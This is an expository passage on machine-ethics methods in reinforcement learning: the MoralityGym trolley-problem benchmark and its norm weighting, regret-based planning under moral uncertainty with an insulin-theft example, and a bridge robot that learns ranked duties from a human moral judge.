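*MoralityGym* converts a ranking of norms into weights. Its 98 scenarios are grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody sacrifices fewer. A *morality chain* lists the norms in order of priority. Each norm i gives a policy a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. The weights are

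$$w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big),$$

where k is the lowest-ranked norm and β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should matter. With β at 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and three have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1.

In the push-or-switch scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Flipping a switch diverts the trolley towards three others, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. One norm prohibits causing harm by a personal act such as a push, and the other requires minimising deaths. We can score each option with either norm ranked first.

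| Action | Deaths | No personal harm ranked first | Fewest deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The scores rank the options as intended, but under the first ranking, two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002. A learning agent could easily miss a difference that small. The weights also only approximate a strict ranking. Pushing somebody in one run out of a thousand lowers the average score by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, which a large enough reduction in deaths can outweigh.

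The researchers compared five agents. One acts at random. Another uses PPO, the learning method described earlier, to maximise the task reward alone. A third also uses PPO but subtracts a weighted moral cost from the reward, which is called reward shaping. The other two are the constrained learners PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The results cover 14 combinations of a morality chain and a scenario, including these five:

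| Scenario and priorities | Random | PPO | Shaped reward | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, no personal harm first | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, no personal harm first | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 |
| Standard switch, least harm | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 |
| Seventh switch variant, least harm | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 |
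| Switch or self-sacrifice, least harm | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.818 | 0.260 | 0.667 |

The agent with the shaped reward came first in all 14 combinations. CPO came second in 12 and did worse than the random agent in the other two. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than the random agent in 13.

These results are stronger evidence against the two constrained learners than against constraints in general. The test score is a weighted sum of the norms, and the moral cost used in training has the same weights, so the shaped reward trains the agent on something close to the test. A constrained learner gains nothing by lowering the cost further once it is within the limit. Similarly, the delivery robot with a tolerance of 1.9 uses its whole allowance, while one with a penalty weight above 5 disturbs nobody. The second robot would score better on a test that counted only disturbance, although the first stayed within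 its limit and delivered much faster.

The constrained learners also received a single cost that merged all the norms. A constrained MDP can give each norm its own limit, which is one of its main advantages over a weighted reward. With a merged cost, a limit of 1 in the push-or-switch scenario permits letting all five people die. When personal harm ranks first, no policy can meet a limit below 0.6, because even flipping the switch has a cost of 0.6. The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian would then keep rising. Results in scenarios where somebody always gets hurt therefore depend heavily on the limit the researchers set.

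Still, PPO-Lagrangian scored lower in six combinations than plain PPO, which did not account for the moral cost. A developer who has to train an agent by trial and error, and whose norms can be combined into one weighted cost, has some reason to try a shaped reward first.

*MoralityGym* acknowledges that a morality chain needs a strict order, so it can't represent a tragic dilemma in which two norms are equally strong.

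### Uncertainty about which theory is right

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* does allow ties between moral theories. Its *multi-moral MDP* replaces the reward with several theories, which stakeholders can rank in order or, if they are unsure, rank equally. The method scores each policy by how likely people are to have good reason to regret it afterwards and chooses the policy with the lowest score.

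In the main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house. A delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

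Suppose two theories are tied in rank. The utilitarian one assigns −10 to each death, and the absolutist one treats any chance of stealing as wrong. The expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. Hal could also wait for an hour and then steal, which has an expected utility of −8. The planner discards this option because it is worse than stealing at once under the utilitarian theory and, since it still involves theft, no better under the absolutist one.

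The planner then compares the possible outcomes of the two remaining policies. Under a given theory, an outcome of one policy counts against an outcome of the other if the first outcome is better and the policy that led to it also had better prospects from the start. The second condition prevents bad luck from counting as a mistake.

Under the utilitarian theory, stealing had better prospects. The outcome in which the theft saves both people therefore counts against the two in which Hal waits and dies, in the first hour (probability 0.6) or the second (0.24). Waiting scores 0.84. Under the absolutist theory, waiting had better prospects, and every outcome with a theft is worse than every outcome without one. Stealing scores 1, so Hal should wait. (The printed formula counts each objection to an outcome separately, which would give stealing a score of 3, but waiting wins either way.)

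The absolute rule wins here almost regardless of the stakes. Even if waiting would kill a hundred people, its score can't exceed 1, because the score measures how often there is something to regret, not how much.

A larger version of the case divides 200 minutes into 10-minute steps, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. He also has a 20% chance of being caught on his way to Carla's house. The theories are now Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing. When all three rank equally, the planner chooses stealing, with a score of 0.237. Without the ban, the score is 0.109, close to the 11% risk that Carla dies.

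The ban adds 0.128 to the score, which is what we would expect if Hal has to avoid capture and survive two steps before he can take the insulin (0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128). It counts only in runs where he steals, and in most runs he is caught or dies first. Waiting means almost certain death, so its score is close to 1. Stealing therefore scores well partly because Hal usually fails to reach the insulin. If he were sure to reach it, every run would include a theft, the score for stealing would rise above 1, and the planner would choose to let him die.

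Ranking the theories changes the result. If Carla's welfare ranks above Hal's, he has to wait, because any risk to her rules out stealing. If his welfare ranks above hers, he steals. Each policy scores 0 under its own ranking, since a theory can't count against a policy that is better under a higher-ranked theory.

An extended version also includes a task and reverses the arrangement in an ECAS. The developer caps the cost of the task, and the planner looks for the most ethical policy within that budget. The cap prevents what the paper calls a "positive moral loop", such as an investment program that donates to charity until the business is bankrupt. If the delivery company accepted a loss of at most 4 in value, for example, the robot would minimise disturbance by taking only the second shortcut. A policy always exists if the budget is large enough for the task.

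The method compares outcomes one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* therefore recommends it for small problems that need closer ethical scrutiny.

### Learning priorities from cases

Conflicts between duties can also be resolved by ranking the rules that create them, without weights or regret. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that carries a package over a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock off, and people in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them. One rule gives the robot a duty to rescue anyone who is in the water, and another gives it a duty not to push in anyone who is on the bridge. When it can't fulfil both duties, it follows the rule with the higher priority.

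The robot learns the rules and their order from a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders. If it drives past a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds the missing rule. The judge can correct the robot's priorities in the same way. Like the programs described earlier that infer rules from examples, this approach is closer to Ross's view than setting a fixed penalty for each duty. It also lets people check the reason behind each decision.

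But the order ranks kinds of duty, not amounts of harm. Dargasz suggests that a robot that puts rescue first, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. The rules in this example record only whether anybody is on the bridge, so the robot would also push three people into the water to save one. Dargasz says one problem with the approach is that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. A judge could teach the robot a separate rule for groups, but only after seeing it make the mistake, so this part of the training should take place in simulation.
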